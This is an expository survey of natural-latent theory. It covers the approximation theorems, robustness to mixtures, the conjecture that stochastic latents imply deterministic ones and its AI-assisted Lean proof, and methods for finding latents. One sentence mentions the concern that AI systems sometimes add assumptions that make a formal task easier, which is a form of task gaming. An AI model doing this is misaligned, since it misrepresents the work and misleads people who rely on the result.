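Causal abstraction uses a map to connect a detailed model to a separate, simple one. *Factored space models* (2024), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, attempts to describe causality between levels within a single model. Ordinary causal graphs handle this badly, because a high-level variable is often an exact function of low-level ones. For example, if a graph includes a room's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, knowing either one makes the other irrelevant to whether the heating comes on. No graph can show both facts without also implying that temperature is unrelated to the heating. A factored space instead represents every possible state of the world as a combination of independent factors, and every variable as a function of them. If the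 factors are three numbers, x, y and z, then x + y is independent of z whatever their probabilities, while x + y and y + z both depend on y. Variables at different levels can therefore share one model. But this approach also starts from variables that someone has supplied, and a rule for choosing the useful ones would have to come from elsewhere.

### Different questions

| | Natural latents | Condensation | Causal abstraction |
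|---|---|---|---|
| Takes as given | Observables and their probabilities | Given variables and their probabilities | A detailed causal model, a candidate simple model and a class of maps |
| Selects the high-level variables | Yes, if a natural latent exists | Yes, by finding a low score | No, it tests candidates |
| Covers interventions | No | No | Yes |
| Proves uniqueness | Yes | Yes, for collections of latents | No |
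| Applied to | Worked examples | Small language models | Neural networks, weather patterns and human brains |

Geiger and colleagues add that neural networks suit causal abstraction best because researchers can measure and change every part of them exactly. The need for such access is also the main limitation of causal abstraction as a general theory of concepts. Two people who want to know whether they mean the same thing by "tree" can compare predictions, but they can't directly change each other's neurons.

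A researcher has to specify a variable, such as the partial sum, before a swap can test it. DAS then searches for where the network holds that variable. A natural latent, by contrast, follows from the probabilities alone. This doesn't help find the partial sum in the adding network, because the only natural latent of three independent numbers is a constant. The partial sum matters because of how the network calculates, which can't be inferred from the inputs.

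The theories also differ on uniqueness. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, but causal abstraction has no such theorem. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues in which several algorithms fit the same network and a single algorithm fits different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map can connect two models even when both models are fixed.

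So the two theories compete less than the word "foundation" suggests. Wentworth and Lorell ask which of Alice's concepts any other mind with the same predictions must be able to express. Geiger and colleagues ask whether a particular system carries out a particular algorithm. The two theories could work together in interpretability. If a network predicts rolls of a biased die and a researcher can read the bias from its activations, the network contains that information but may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher could swap in the activations from a differently biased die and see whether the predictions change to match. The idle neuron example shows that even this evidence would not be conclusive.

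They also share a weakness, which is that neither theory explains which variables to start from. Theorem 2 lets Alice's latent be any function of Bob's, however complicated, but the theorem isn't trivial, because no function can recover information that Bob's latent lacks. An alignment map has more freedom because it redefines the variables themselves. Natural latents are just as sensitive to the choice of variables, as the example of the two particles showed. Wentworth and Lorell avoid the problem by taking the observables as given, and Geiger and colleagues avoid it by restricting the maps.

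## Whether the theorems survive approximation

One percent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent, so the theorems are useful in practice only if they tolerate error. Theorems 1 and 2 allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, and these errors add. This leaves open how small the error must be for the result to be meaningful, what happens if Alice and Bob disagree slightly about the observables, and whether the restriction to deterministic latents excludes cases that matter.

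### How small an error has to be

Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, regardless of how much information the observables share. This makes a constant look better than it should when the observables share little, because its only error is their mutual information. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, two flips share 0.08 bits, so a constant is a natural latent for them with an error of 0.08 bits. That is not much worse than the 0.046 bits for Alice's hidden digit, although the digit accounts for everything the two copies share and the constant accounts for none of what the flips share.

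A formula in *approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows how far the raw numbers can mislead. Take two normally distributed observables with correlation ρ, and write the mediation error as −½ log₂(1 − r²), which is the mutual information of two such variables with correlation r. For any latent, even a stochastic one, the larger of the two redundancy errors is then at least

½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

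Tolerating more mediation error raises r, which lowers this minimum. The largest of the three errors is smallest when r = ρ/(1 + ρ). At that value, all three errors are 0.04 bits for a correlation of 0.3 and 0.21 bits for a correlation of 0.99. A cutoff of 0.1 bits would therefore accept the weakly related pair, which shares 0.07 bits, and reject the strongly related pair, which shares 2.8 bits. Yet the error is 58% of the shared information for the weakly related pair and 7% for the strongly related pair.

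Theorem 1 is informative only when the errors add up to less than the redund's entropy, because Bob's latent can't leave more of the redund undetermined than that. Suppose two seismometers each record whether a strong earthquake struck on a given day, and one strikes on one day in 1,000. Whether one struck has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, because strong earthquakes are rare, however much they matter. If the errors add up to 0.02 bits, the theorem doesn't rule out that Bob's latent contains no information about earthquakes.

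Grouping the observables helps, though not always by making the errors smaller. The figures below are in bits, for two batches of coin flips with the coin's bias as the latent. The redundancy error is the stochastic kind, which is the information one batch adds about the bias when the other is already known.

| Flips in each batch | Information the batches share | Redundancy error for each batch |
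|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.9 | 0.50 |

The error levels off at half a bit as the batches grow. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* explains why, using a die as the example. A second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds half a bit of information, however large the batches are. Grouping works here because the information the batches share keeps growing while the error stays near half a bit.

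For a coarser latent, such as the median in Carol's example, the error itself shrinks. With 100,000 flips in each batch instead of 1,000, fewer coins are close enough to fair to leave the median uncertain, and its redundancy error falls from 0.058 bits to about 0.006. But grouping also means the latent no longer covers anything shared only within a batch.

### Agents who almost agree

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents have converged on the same predictions, but real agents agree only roughly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) proves that when two agents' predictions differ by a few bits of relative entropy, their natural latents can differ by much more.

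In the counterexample, a million random bits, X1, enter a communication line, and a million bits, X2, come out. X2 is identical to X1 if the line works, and random and unrelated to X1 if it is broken. Alice thinks the line is broken with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob thinks it works with probability 2⁻⁵⁰.

X1 is a natural latent for Alice. It mediates exactly, and X2 determines it unless the line is broken, so the redundancy error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent, with a mediation error of about the same size. Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, yet the relative entropy between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, because each gives the other's favoured hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

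More generally, with N digits and a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, the relative entropy is about k bits and the errors are about N·2⁻ᵏ. The errors become tiny once k is somewhat larger than log₂ N, so the difference between the latents can be exponentially larger than the difference between the predictions.

Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but Alice is almost certain that the strings match and Bob is almost certain that they don't. A single look at the line would show which of them is right. Wentworth considers whether relative entropy is the wrong measure of closeness, but he prefers to keep it because it fits the methods of information theory and thermodynamics.

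Measuring closeness differently would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose Bob instead gives the line a 1% chance of being broken, and Alice's view is unchanged. The relative entropy is now 0.014 bits in one direction and 0.42 bits in the other, so their predictions are close. By Bob's estimate, however, X2 leaves 1% of the million bits in Alice's latent undetermined, so the redundancy error is 10,000 bits, while Alice puts it at a billionth of a bit. This loss is modest relative to the size of the latent, but Theorem 1 would have guaranteed almost none.

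One reader doubted that the original result was a flaw. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment could lead neuroscientists to replace one theory of the brain with another, and their concepts ought to change then. The reader also suggested that realistic agents would have separate latents for "the line works" and "the line is broken", with a probability for each, rather than look for one latent that fits their overall predictions.

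This suggestion works in the example. The latent is the common string if X1 and X2 match, and a blank if they don't. In both Alice's model and Bob's, either observable determines the latent to within about 2⁻⁴⁴ bits, and the latent mediates almost perfectly. Alice and Bob agree completely about what each value of the latent implies for the observables, and disagree only about how likely each value is.

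In July 2024, Wentworth added a more general result to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Each agent builds a latent by drawing a fresh copy of every observable given all the others. The comparison measures how differently the agents would predict the observables if they were told the same latent value. By the chain rule for relative entropy, this difference averages at most (n + 1)·D(P‖Q) for n observables, where P and Q are the agents' predictions. In the example, the bound is 150 bits rather than a million, and Wentworth estimates the actual figure at about 100. He calls the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of observables.

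### Latents that stay natural when the weights change

Alice's and Bob's predictions mix the same two hypotheses with different weights. A month later, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (Wentworth, 2024) addressed mixtures of this kind. The original motivation was to explain what makes redness the same in a marker and a car, given that it may be a natural latent over the parts of each.

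Let the mixture be w1·P1 + w2·P2 + …, with weights that add up to 1, and let a fixed rule give the latent's probabilities for each value of the observables. If the latent is natural to within ε for every choice of weights, then it is natural to within ε under each Pk separately, because one choice puts all the weight on Pk. The latent for the communication line meets this condition, since its redundancy errors are at most 1 bit whatever the weights, and its mediation error is negligible.

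Wentworth also gives a more ambitious version, which assumes only that the errors are at most ε at the current weights and that their gradient with respect to the weights is zero there. He concludes that the latent is natural under each Pk to within ε/wk. This is correct for redundancy, even without the gradient assumption, because a mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the errors under the separate distributions.

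For mediation, the error has to stay small over the whole range of mixture weights, which is the version with the immediate proof. A zero gradient at a single set of weights is not enough. Suppose two random bits always match under P1 and always differ under P2. In an equal mixture they are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent. Their mutual information is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero. But under P1 alone, the bits share 1 bit of information that the constant does not account for.

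These results show how agents who disagree can still share a latent if they choose the right one. They don't show that agents will choose it, or that a suitable one exists for every pair of similar predictions.

### The claim that deterministic latents lose nothing

Before their September 2025 paper replaced stochastic latents with deterministic ones, Wentworth and Lorell cared more about keeping their results general enough to apply to reality than about getting the cleanest guarantee of translation. If stochastic natural latents were common and deterministic ones rare, the cleaner theorems about deterministic latents would apply to much less of the world.

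In the exact case, the common part of the observables is a deterministic natural latent whenever a stochastic one exists. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case. The proof had to show that if some stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, then some deterministic one has errors of about the same size. The errors could be larger by a factor of 2 or 3, but the bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones and fall to zero along with ε.

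They announced their own proof four months later. The rest of the proof depended on a resampling step, for which the errors were at most 9ε. That step replaces the latent Λ with Λ′, a fresh draw from its distribution given X2. Someone who knows X2 then learns nothing more about Λ′ from X1, so one of the redundancy conditions holds exactly.

The rest of the argument, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, uses a latent of this kind that can't improve on any condition without doing worse on another. Calculus shows that if two of its values can occur with the same value of X2, both imply the same distribution for X1. Merging the two values therefore makes no condition worse. After all such mergers, X2 determines the latent.

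*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the argument for the resampling step. If a latent is replaced with a meaningless blank most of the time and left alone with probability p, all its errors shrink by a factor of p. It therefore seemed sufficient to prove the bound for extremely small errors. In that range, Wentworth and Lorell replaced relative entropy with twice the squared Hellinger distance,

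2 Σ (√P[x] − √Q[x])²,

which behaves like distance in ordinary geometry. (They measured information in natural units, which doesn't affect the ratios.) Three steps, each of length at most √(ε/2), lead from one distribution to the other. The total length is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice its square is 9ε.

### Why no constant works for resampling

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, the critic of natural abstractions discussed earlier, had planned to compete for the bounty but studied the proof instead. In October 2025, after about 20 hours, they found that the approximation was invalid. Twice the squared Hellinger distance is close to relative entropy only if the ratio of each outcome's probabilities under P and Q is close to 1. Adding blanks makes both probabilities small but doesn't change their ratio. For example, if an outcome has probability 0.5 under P and 0.1 under Q, the relative entropy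 remains about 1.3 times the approximation however many blanks one adds. The discrepancy grows without limit as the ratio becomes more extreme.

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which resampling made the error more than ten times larger. According to their *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Lorell helped them strengthen it to show that the increase can be arbitrarily large.

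A simple example shows how this can happen. Let X1 be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and let X2 be a copy in which a 0 turns into a 1 with a small probability δ, while a 1 always stays the same. The latent Λ is an alarm that rings with a tiny probability z if X1 is 1, and never rings if X1 is 0. X2 adds nothing about the alarm to what X1 already reveals, and X1 adds very little to what X2 reveals:

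I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≈ (z/2) · log₂(1 + δ).

Now draw a new alarm, Λ′, from the distribution of the alarm given X2. The new alarm sometimes rings when X2 is 1 only because of a copying error. To someone who knows that X1 is 0, a ring proves that such an error has occurred, and the rarer the error, the more information the ring carries:

I(Λ′; X2 | X1) ≈ (z/2) · δ/(1 + δ) · log₂(1/δ).

In this example, resampling multiplies the error by roughly ln(1/δ). The factor is 4.6 if one 0 in a hundred turns into a 1, and 13.8 if one in a million does. Any proposed constant, including 9, fails when δ is small enough. This example does not refute the conjecture itself, because X1 is a good deterministic natural latent for the pair.

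Wentworth and Lorell at first thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The flaw did not affect Theorems 1 and 2, whose proofs don't use resampling, or the approximate uniqueness of deterministic natural latents, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had established in July 2024. But the claim that deterministic latents lose no generality was again a conjecture.

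### A different measure of error

On 31 October 2025, Lorell repaired the resampling step by changing the measure. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares two distributions, U and V, with their average, M:

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

No probability in U or V can be more than twice the corresponding probability in M, so a single outcome never counts as more than one bit of evidence. This removes the effect that caused the bad result in the alarm example. The square root of the divergence is also a true distance, so the geometric argument works without approximation.

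Suppose a latent's Jensen–Shannon errors are ε1 and ε2 for the two redundancy conditions and ε_med for mediation. If one resamples it from X1, one redundancy error becomes zero, and the other two errors are at most

(2√ε1 + √ε2)² and (2√ε1 + √ε_med)².

If the original errors are all ε, both bounds are 9ε, the figure in the failed theorem.

Lorell was unsure whether the whole theory should switch to this measure. It can never exceed 1 bit, so it can't distinguish losing a few digits of a long string from losing the entire string. The diagrammatic proof of Theorem 1 also requires adding errors, and errors measured this way can't simply be added. The repair covered only resampling, so it did not prove the conjecture about deterministic latents.

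### Numerical evidence for the conjecture

Gillen and Harwood kept using the original measure. They noted that three deterministic latents are always available. A constant has an error of I(X1; X2), a copy of X1 has an error of H(X1|X2), and a copy of X2 has an error of H(X2|X1). The best deterministic latent therefore has an error no larger than the smallest of these. If no stochastic latent could have an error much smaller than that minimum, the conjecture would follow.

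A reader pointed out that this plan can't work in general. Suppose two strings of 2k random bits have the same first half and unrelated second halves. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but all three quantities are k bits. For larger variables, a proof would have to consider latents other than constants and copies.

*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported encouraging numerical results. When the observables were single bits, the total error of the best deterministic latent was at most about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. For observables with three possible values, the worst reliable ratios were about 1.79, though the search often got stuck on latents that were not the best available. The paper also came close to a proof for two fair bits. It gave an explicit stochastic latent that no small change could improve, but did not rule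 out a better one elsewhere. It suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

### The machine-checked proof

Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. For any X1 and X2 with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function Γ of the pair such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1)],

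with C = 1771. In words, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1771 times the total error of the best stochastic one. The same C applies to all distributions and to observables of any finite size.

The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Lorell did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose because he considered the argument too ugly to read. A Lean proof can't contain an ordinary logical mistake, but the formal statement might differ from what its author intended. Readers raised this worry because AI systems sometimes add assumptions that make a task easier.

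One reader had written a separate formal statement of the conjecture before the announcement, without using AI, and a short piece of connecting code was enough to derive that statement from Lorell's proof. The result also passed a stricter checking program designed to catch attempts to cheat. The theorem is thus very well verified, although nobody claims to understand its proof.

Other contributors, also working with AI systems, soon reduced C to 698 and then to 96. One reader reported a formal proof that C is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

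The size of C matters because errors are measured in absolute bits. For two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the bias is a stochastic latent with a total error of about 1 bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits. The guarantee would beat a constant only if each batch had about 10⁵⁸ flips. If C were 2, the guarantee would be informative for batches of 1,000. As it stands, the theorem establishes that deterministic latents lose no generality in the limit of very small errors, but its bound is too loose to be useful in examples like this one.

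A reader working with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 extended the result to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The first draft turned out to cover only weak redundancy, but a later version also covers strong redundancy and everything in between. The reader doubted that the theorem was particularly important to the wider study of natural abstractions, compared with much of the work that remains.

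The errors also have to be added together. Another reader hoped for a stronger theorem that would keep the mediation error no higher than before and increase only the redundancy errors by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample. Let X2 be a copy of a fair bit X1 that is wrong 1% of the time, and let Λ reveal X1 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise be blank. Λ has a mediation error 0.1% lower than that of a constant, and a total redundancy error of only 0.00008 bits. The constant's mediation error is therefore slightly too high, and every other deterministic latent has a total redundancy error of at least 0.08 bits, a thousand times that of Λ. Making Λ reveal X1 less often increases this ratio without limit.

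The counterexample works because a stochastic latent can randomly mix two options, here a constant and a copy of X1, in any proportion, whereas a deterministic latent has to be one or the other. If the theorem allowed even a small fixed increase in mediation error, the constant would qualify once Λ revealed X1 rarely enough. A version that weights mediation and redundancy unequally in the total might also be true, but so far there is a proof only for equal weights.

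## How often natural latents exist and how to find them

The theorems describe what follows if two observables have a natural latent, but many pairs have none. Wentworth and Lorell give an exact condition for one to exist, and a small table of probabilities shows how strict that condition is.

### Blocks in a table of probabilities

Wentworth and Lorell use the term *deterministic constraint* for an equation f1(X1) = f2(X2) between the observables that holds with probability 1. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the shared value of the two sides of such an equation, as they are in the table below.

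| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The nonzero entries form two blocks, and either observable determines which block the pair is in. Within each block the rows are proportional (0.24 is to 0.06 as 0.16 is to 0.04), so once the block is known, X1 doesn't help predict X2. The block is therefore an exact natural latent, with an entropy of 1 bit.

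If we change the top block to 0.25 and 0.05 in the first row and 0.15 and 0.05 in the second, its rows are no longer proportional. The table then has no exact natural latent, because the block no longer satisfies mediation exactly and a finer latent would fail redundancy. The block is still an excellent approximate natural latent, with a mediation error of 0.004 bits.

The zeros matter more, because the two observables must never imply different values of the latent. In a gas, for example, if one chunk is at 10 °C, another chunk must almost never be at 20 °C. A table without zeros has an exact natural latent only if the observables are independent, in which case a constant is a natural latent.

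Suppose we move 1% of the probability in the original table to the empty cells, spread evenly. If the latent is the block that X1 falls in, X2 then leaves 0.08 bits of it undetermined. If we move 20% instead, the latent's total error rises to 0.70 bits. A constant has an error of only 0.31 bits, so the block is no longer worth treating as a shared concept.

Exact natural latents are rare among all possible distributions. A four-by-four probability table has 15 free parameters, but it has only five if it consists of two two-by-two blocks with the variables independent within each block. A table chosen at random has practically no chance of having an exact natural latent. If good natural latents are common in practice, the reason must be how the world works and which variables people choose to look at.

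### What a system remembers

Physical systems give a reason to hope that natural latents are common. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* argues that nearly all functions are sensitive to their inputs, so a few unknown inputs are enough to make the outputs unpredictable. The exceptions are conserved quantities. A system that conserves a few quantities and loses all other information over time has a natural latent between its earlier and later states.

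Wentworth and Lorell describe this for a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose that over some number of steps, part of the state almost certainly stays the same and the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The first and last states then both reveal the part that stayed the same, and they have almost nothing else in common.

Suppose a molecule is in a container with two chambers joined by a pinhole, and each chamber has a left and a right half. At each step the molecule changes halves with probability 30% and, independently, changes chambers with probability 0.01%. It is equally likely to start in any of the four places. Let X1 be its place at the start, X2 its place some steps later, and the latent the chamber it started in. X1 determines the latent, so its redundancy error is zero, and the table gives only the error for X2, in bits.

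| Steps | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 10 | less than 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.001 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.001 | 0.99 |

After one step, the molecule is still likely to be in the same half, and the chamber doesn't explain why. After ten steps, the half it started in barely affects where it is, but the chamber still does, so the chamber is a very good natural latent. After 10,000 steps, the starting chamber barely matters either, and a constant has an error of only 0.013 bits. A natural latent of this kind therefore exists only over a certain range of times, which is wide when the molecule moves between halves much faster than between chambers.

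A conserved quantity may still fail as a natural latent if we divide the system differently. Take a string of independent fair bits and let the latent be its *parity*, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. If each bit is an observable, parity fails both conditions. Someone who has seen every bit but one is completely uncertain about the parity, so it fails even weak redundancy. It fails mediation because the independent bits become dependent given the parity, since anyone who knows the parity and all but one of the bits can work out the last one. The mediation error is 1 bit, whereas a constant latent has no error.

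In a forum discussion, one participant objected that parity can behave as energy does in a gas. Suppose two randomly chosen bits of a string flip at every step. The parity never changes, and if there are at least three bits, all other information about the starting string eventually disappears. For example, a string that starts as 000 is 000 after five steps with probability 24.7%, and is 011, 101 or 110 with probability 25.1% each. If X1 is the whole string at the start and X2 is the whole string much later, parity is very nearly an exact natural latent.

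The other participant replied that parity fails as a latent for the bits at a single time. Both were right, because the first was dividing the system by time and the second by position. The temperature of an isolated gas at equilibrium is a natural latent under both divisions, between distant chunks of the gas and between the states of one chunk at well-separated times.

### Choosing the observables

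Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and X2 as separated in space or time, but the theorems allow any division that both agents share. Without some restriction on the division, natural latents are too easy to create.

If the observables can overlap, almost anything can be a natural latent. For example, if X1 is the first and second results of three dice rolls and X2 is the second and third, then the second result is an exact natural latent, even though the rolls are independent.

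Forbidding overlap is not enough. Let U be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and let V record whether an unrelated alarm rings, which it does 1% of the time. U and V are independent, so their only natural latent is a constant. Now let X1 be U, and let X2 be U, flipped whenever the alarm rings. Together, X1 and X2 contain the same information as U and V, because the alarm rang exactly when X1 and X2 differ. But X1 and X2 agree 99% of the time, so X1 is a natural latent for them with an error of 0.08 bits.

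A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post argued that physics rules out most such tricks. Causes act locally, and an agent's senses and limbs are in particular places at particular times, so the agent has to divide the world in roughly a particular way. X2 in the last example would be ruled out because it mixes a coin in one place with an alarm in another. The reader accepted that agents could still choose coarser or finer divisions, but expected locality to determine most of what matters.

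Locality narrows the choice of division but doesn't determine it. Dividing the string of bits by position and dividing it by time are both local, and they give different latents. A theory of which concepts minds share would have to specify which divisions minds use, or show that the important latents are the same under many divisions.

Another suggestion was to divide each object into aspects. Donuts from several boxes may have no natural latent as whole objects, but their sizes could have one when separated from their flavours. The reader who proposed this warned that car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers all have something in common if one looks hard enough, and that a method that finds a concept for that collection is not finding abstractions. The proposed safeguard was to reject a latent if it covers too little of the information in the original objects. However,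 that test would also reject temperature, which is a negligible fraction of the information in the exact state of a gas.

### Resampling every observable

In most of the examples so far, someone guessed a latent, such as the bias of a coin, and then checked it. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how to construct one from the probabilities alone. The method draws a new value for each observable from its distribution given all the other observables. Together, the new values, written X′, are the latent.

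Suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of one die. To replace the first batch, we estimate the die's bias from the other 1,000 rolls, draw a bias at random from the range this estimate allows, and generate 500 new rolls with it. We replace the other two batches the same way, always estimating the bias from the original rolls. The new batches have nearly the same bias as the old ones and are otherwise unrelated to them. For independent observables, such as the bits in the parity example, X′ contains no information about the originals, so it is equivalent to a constant, as it should be.

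In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that X′ is an approximate natural latent whenever one exists. The later post proves this for three or more observables under strong redundancy. If some latent has mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε, the errors of X′ are at most 16ε. The proof doesn't rely on the failed bound for resampling a latent from one observable. The conjecture was still open for weak redundancy when the post appeared.

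The post tests the method on artificial data. The hidden variable has a standard normal distribution, and 24 instruments measure it, each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.5. The table compares the hidden variable with X′ and gives all errors in bits.

| | Hidden variable | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation error | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy error | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy error | 0.030 | 0.030 |

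One measurement reduces the variance of the hidden variable to a fifth, while all 24 reduce it to 1/97. This difference accounts for the 2.139 bits. X′ does about as well as the hidden variable, and using it doesn't require knowing that the hidden variable exists. Because the error of X′ is 2.131 bits, the theorem also implies that no latent for these measurements has all its errors below about 0.13 bits.

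The method has two drawbacks. It requires the distribution of each observable given all the others, which is often intractable to compute. X′ is also as large as the original data and full of fresh noise, so it contains the concept but doesn't isolate it. For the die, X′ is 1,500 new rolls rather than an estimate of the bias.

A reader who asked how to find the natural latents in Llama, Meta's family of language models, was told that resampling is mainly useful for ruling out better latents. According to the reply, researchers would typically find a candidate inside the network by any method and then check the two conditions. Whether to check them by sampling data or by analysing the model's workings was "a big open question".

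### Maximizing shared information

A second method turns the search into an optimization problem. For a latent that is a function of n observables, let S be the sum of its mutual information with each of them, and let TC (the *total correlation*) be the divergence of the observables from independence. Then

mediation error = TC + H(Λ) − S,

total redundancy error = n · H(Λ) − S.

For a given entropy H(Λ), increasing S reduces both errors by the same amount, so one can find the latent with the largest S at each entropy and compare these latents. In the block table, TC is 1 bit. The block has an entropy of 1 bit and shares 1 bit with each observable, so S is 2 bits and both errors are zero.

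*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* uses this result to propose a test for existence, which compares the lowest entropy of any mediator with the highest entropy of any redund. Between these two values, a higher-entropy latent has a smaller mediation error but a larger redundancy error, and a natural latent exists when the gap between the values closes. The post also proves that if a minimal mediator exists, the mediator with the least entropy is equivalent to it. This makes the minimal mediator easier to find, because comparing entropies is easier than checking a latent against every other mediator.

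However, the test is misleading when its conditions must hold exactly. For two bits that disagree 1% of the time, the gap is nearly as wide as possible (from 0 to at least 0.99 bits), yet either bit is a good approximate natural latent. A practical version would have to allow small errors in the redund and the mediator.

Searching for a natural latent takes a lot of computation. Two observables with four values each have 16 combinations, and there are about 10 billion ways to sort them into groups. For anything larger, researchers would need methods that improve a latent step by step, and these can get stuck before they reach the best one.

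### Searching data for triples

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching datasets for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. This works because any one of the three can serve as the latent for the other two. With X3 as the latent, the search measures the mediation error, I(X1; X2 | X3), and the two redundancy errors, I(X3; X2 | X1) and I(X3; X1 | X2).

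For example, suppose three clerks copy a hidden digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each miscopies it with probability 1/200. Any two copies share 0.92 bits, but only 0.025 bits once the third is known, so the triple passes easily. The search must also check that the variables share information, because three independent variables pass with zero error.

With 1,000 variables there are about 166 million triples, which a computer can check if each variable has few values. But the search misses latents that show up only in groups of variables. For example, two flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 share 0.04 bits given a third flip, about half of what they share without it. Batches of flips would work much better, but finding them would require trying different groupings, which grow in number far faster than triples do.

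Once a triple is found, the post proposes computing the deterministic constraint between its members. The 2026 proof shows that a deterministic latent exists, within loose bounds, but gives no practical method for computing it.

### Estimating the errors from samples

All three methods assume that the probabilities are known, but a dataset contains only a finite sample. The simplest approach is to use the observed frequencies as probabilities. This tends to overstate dependence, because chance fluctuations look like real patterns. If X1 and X2 are independent given X3 and each variable has k values, all reasonably common, the estimate of I(X1; X2 | X3) from a large sample of N cases averages about

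k(k − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 10,000 cases, this false dependence is 0.0001 bits for variables with two values, but 0.06 bits for variables with ten, more than twice the true error for the three clerks. Corrections for this bias exist, but they work poorly when most combinations of values never appear in the sample.

Large observables cause a worse problem. A batch of 500 coin flips has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible values, so no batch is likely to appear twice in any dataset. Each batch is paired with only one value of the latent, so the estimate of H(Λ|X1) is zero for every Λ, and even pure noise looks like a perfect redund. Researchers can avoid this by summarizing each batch as its number of heads, or by assuming a form for the distribution, as the test with 24 instruments did. But both methods require a judgement about what matters, which is what researchers were searching for.

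There appears to be no published application of any of these three methods to real data.

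## The information bottleneck theory of deep learning as a precedent

The searches for natural latents have a close precedent that researchers did apply to neural networks. Between 2015 and 2017, Naftali Tishby and his colleagues proposed that networks succeed by discarding whatever in their input doesn't help predict the right answer. They relied on a method for finding the smallest useful summary of data, which turns out to be a way to search for natural latents. The method is still sound, but most of their claims about ordinary networks did not hold up in general.

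### Keeping only what predicts something else

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant part of a signal X as whatever helps to predict a second variable Y. For example, X might be a recording of speech and Y its transcript. The recording contains far more information than the transcript, and someone who wants only the words can throw most of it away. The standard theory of lossy compression needs a person to specify in advance how bad each kind of error is, whereas in the bottleneck method the choice of Y determines what to keep.

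Their method looks for a summary T, computed from X alone and possibly with some randomness, that minimizes

I(T; X) − β · I(T; Y).

The first term is the cost of what T keeps about X, and the second is the reward for what T says about Y. The number β sets the exchange rate. At β = 0 the best summary is a constant, and as β grows the best summary becomes more detailed. It always satisfies

P[t | x] = (P[t] / Z) · 2^(−β · D(P[Y|x] ‖ P[Y|t])),

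where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two recordings therefore tend to get the same summary when they lead to similar predictions about the transcript. The smallest summary that keeps all the relevant information is the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y.

### When compression loses nothing

Now let the two variables be the observables X1 and X2. Since T is computed from X1, someone who knows X1 learns nothing more about T from X2, so I(T; X2 | X1) = 0 and one redundancy condition holds automatically. We get the other redundancy error by expanding I(T; X1, X2) in two orders, and the mediation error by expanding I(X1, T; X2) in two orders:

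I(T; X1 | X2) = I(T; X1) − I(T; X2)

I(X1; X2 | T) = I(X1; X2) − I(T; X2)

Both errors are zero exactly when

I(T; X1) = I(T; X2) = I(X1; X2).

If T satisfies these equalities, it is an exact stochastic natural latent, and in the exact case this implies that a deterministic one also exists. Conversely, an exact deterministic natural latent is a function of X1, so it is a possible T, and it satisfies the equalities because its errors are zero. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if some T keeps everything in X1 that is relevant to X2 and nothing else.

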